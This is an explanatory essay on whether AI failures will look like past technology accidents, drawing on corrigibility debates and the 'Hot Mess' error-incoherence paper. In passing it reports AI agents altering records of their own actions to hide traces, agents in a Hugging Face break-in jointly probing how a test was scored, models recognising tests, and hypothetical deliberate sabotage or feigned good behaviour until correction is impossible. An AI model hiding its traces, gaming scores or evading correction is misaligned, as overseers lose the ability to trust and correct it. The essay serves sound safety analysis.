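One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a hidden failure in a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would not be available when a prediction was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that institutions become cautious after surprises like this, which gives them time to learn.

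The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied that the least cautious adopters determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites a study that found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. It also cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owner took it down briefly, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterwards. The group's main concern is adoption inside AI companies, which face few of a hospital's obstacles and can use each model to help build the next. It agrees that progress will be continuous, but warns that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI need not be continuous with past technologies.

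The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the original argument, because it happened during a test, where hospitals' caution could not have prevented it. In their essay of September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also say they underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be much better at some tasks than others, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They no longer take companies' control of AI for granted, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still put more hope in better control of agents than in alignment.

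They think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. The misbehaving agents became widely known while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is evidence for the hypothesis, since the public reaction came before any disaster. But the sample is selected, because an agent that hid its traces well would not be in it. Partly successful attempts at hiding may be the best evidence of what the sample is missing. Some agents made small alterations to records of their own actions. This fits a gradual improvement in hiding, which supports the continuity hypothesis but also suggests that later failures may be harder to see.

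### What makes AI harder to correct

Airliners became safe because many similar aircraft flew for years while engineers changed the design slowly. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and the new model may differ in ways that matter for safety. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 less than three months apart, and the newer model was much more likely to identify a test when asked. The old model's behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to the new one's.

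Older machines, such as the Comet airliner, also had no reason to hide their defects from inspectors. A capable AI system pursuing the wrong aim might have a reason to behave well until nobody could correct it, since correction would stop it from achieving that aim. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the record of accidental product failures cannot settle the question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares alignment with building space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can't bring back a probe such as Mars Polar Lander for repairs. A reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can respond. In computer security, an attacker searches for the one input that nobody considered. Yudkowsky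 and Soares argue that alignment combines these difficulties, and that engineers understand AI much less well than they understand rockets or reactors.

The reactor comparison depends on how small the margin for error can be. A reactor runs steadily when each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last. If each generation were 0.1% larger and took a ten-thousandth of a second, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. At that excess, power actually grows by only one or two per cent a second, because about 0.65% of the neutrons are released late, which slows the chain reaction. Once the excess passes 0.65%, the late neutrons no longer limit its growth, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986. Nuclear engineers know this threshold and design around it, but nobody has measured a comparable threshold for AI or shown that one exists.

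Some reviewers rejected the claim that humanity will get only one attempt. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it depends on a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book does little to establish. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism. If abilities grow in steps, each model gives people some practice for the next. Even space probes allow some practice, since NASA corrected Polar Lander's flaw in its twin, which landed safely as Phoenix. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in substance, that the first system able to overpower people will be in a situation no earlier system has faced. That makes it more like Ariane 5, for which experience with Ariane 4 was misleading.

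Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) objects that journalists accept warnings from people in the AI industry with little scrutiny and give the industry's critics much less attention. That is a reason to examine the analogies carefully, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

### Whether people can learn before the critical attempt

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, meaning the first time a failure would be unrecoverable. He rejected the separate claim that they can't learn anything useful from failures before then. Researchers can build small models with deliberate flaws, test whether their methods find the flaws, and learn from the results. But he worried that nothing forces a company to finish this work. A bridge that sways has to close, but a company can build a powerful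 AI system without having solved alignment.

Wentworth concluded in the essay that research on training models from human ratings does little good, whether iterative design works or fails. One critic called this a false dichotomy, arguing that iterative design can work to varying degrees and that people survive if it works well enough. Better training methods might be enough to reach that threshold, even if they also hide some problems.

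Wentworth replied that companies will improve these methods without help from alignment researchers, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs. Extra work would matter only if the ordinary effort fell only slightly short, which he thinks is unlikely.

Wentworth's reply depends on how uncertain the difficulty is. If the effort needed could lie anywhere within ten powers of ten, all equally likely, doubling the effort has about a 3% chance of turning failure into success. If the range is a single power of ten, the chance is about 30%. Wentworth is more pessimistic than this argument requires, since he thinks iterative design will almost certainly fail. The critic answered that it may still be best to aim for the worlds in the middle, even if they make up only 5% of the total.

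In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), alignment researcher Max Harms tests Wentworth's pessimism on an imagined AI system called Yunna. Harms wants AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown from the person responsible for it. Yunna is about as capable as a team of a thousand very clever people, and training has made her roughly corrigible in familiar situations. Her developers read her reasoning, examine her internals and set traps for her. Harms asks whether they could improve her step by step until she was fully corrigible.

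Harms finds that five of Wentworth's reasons for failure overlap and reduces them to three. He roughly estimates that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project 25% of the time, deception or hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility means 70%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If the same circumstances tended to cause all three, the failures would overlap and the chance could be as high as 30%. Harms calls the figures thinking out loud, and he would still consider it reckless to build a corrigible superintelligence. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether the attempt is certain to fail.

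In the comments, Wentworth objects that training selects for what a system writes and not for how it thinks. A system can learn to sound as if it has searched its own mind for problems, which may be easier than actually searching. Harms compares this to a student who passes algebra tests. The student might be cheating, but answering harder questions, passing in an empty room, or writing an essay on the principles would each be some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks this kind of indirect evidence usually fails in practice, because people are wrong about what they are measuring. The Hubble case supports his view, since Perkin-Elmer's opticians polished the telescope's mirror to match a faulty instrument. But it also supports Harms, because two other measurements showed the error and someone could have checked it.

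### Whether AI failures will look like accidents

The accident precedents fit AI best if its failures are like accidents, with no purpose behind them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer evidence that they will be. Most of them worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. Suppose another model answers a four-option question correctly 40% of the time and picks each wrong option 20% of the time. Measured by squared error, its bias² is 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 60%.

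Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. They used science and general-knowledge exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and asked each question at least 30 times. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long attempts were again more scattered. As the Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

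In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

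If they are right, many of the older remedies carry over. Scattered failures appear in tests about as often as in similar use, so the rule of three applies to them. Averaging several attempts also helps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from one model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. In the four-option example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance to 0.072 and leave the bias² at 0.48. Checking a model against its own copies therefore reduces random mistakes but not the ones the copies share. This helps less with actions than with answers, because an agent often can't undo what it has done.

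Critics mainly dispute the step from scattered answers to harmless aims. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model can have a tiny error made up almost entirely of variance, and that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition. The measure also makes rare failures look incoherent, even when they are deliberate. A model might sabotage its task on purpose in one run out of ten and behave perfectly in the others. If sabotage counts as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.1, the bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%. For any failure with probability *p* in a given situation, the score is 1 − *p*.

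RobertM also argues that the paper basically assumes away models that scheme and deceive. A commenter on his post who appears to be one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the main experiment does not determine the conclusion. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the paper's single measure mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

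Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that tests with known answers can't show whether a model stays accurate in open-ended use. She describes a failure called epistemic drift, in which a model stays consistent and passes validation while its answers gradually move away from the truth. Her evidence is that 43% of recalls in a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices came within a year of approval. That figure is a share of recalls, not of approved devices, and early failures may have causes other than drift. But her description fits the mortgage models well, since they kept giving consistent ratings while lending changed.

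Hägele and colleagues note an important exception, which is tasks where the training objective doesn't match what developers want. They believe the two matched closely in the tasks they used. Where they don't match, the researchers worry that the mismatch will account for most of the error as models improve, because better models will be better at pursuing the wrong objective. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like this exception than like an industrial accident, because hundreds of agents worked together to find out how the test was scored, although some refused to take part.
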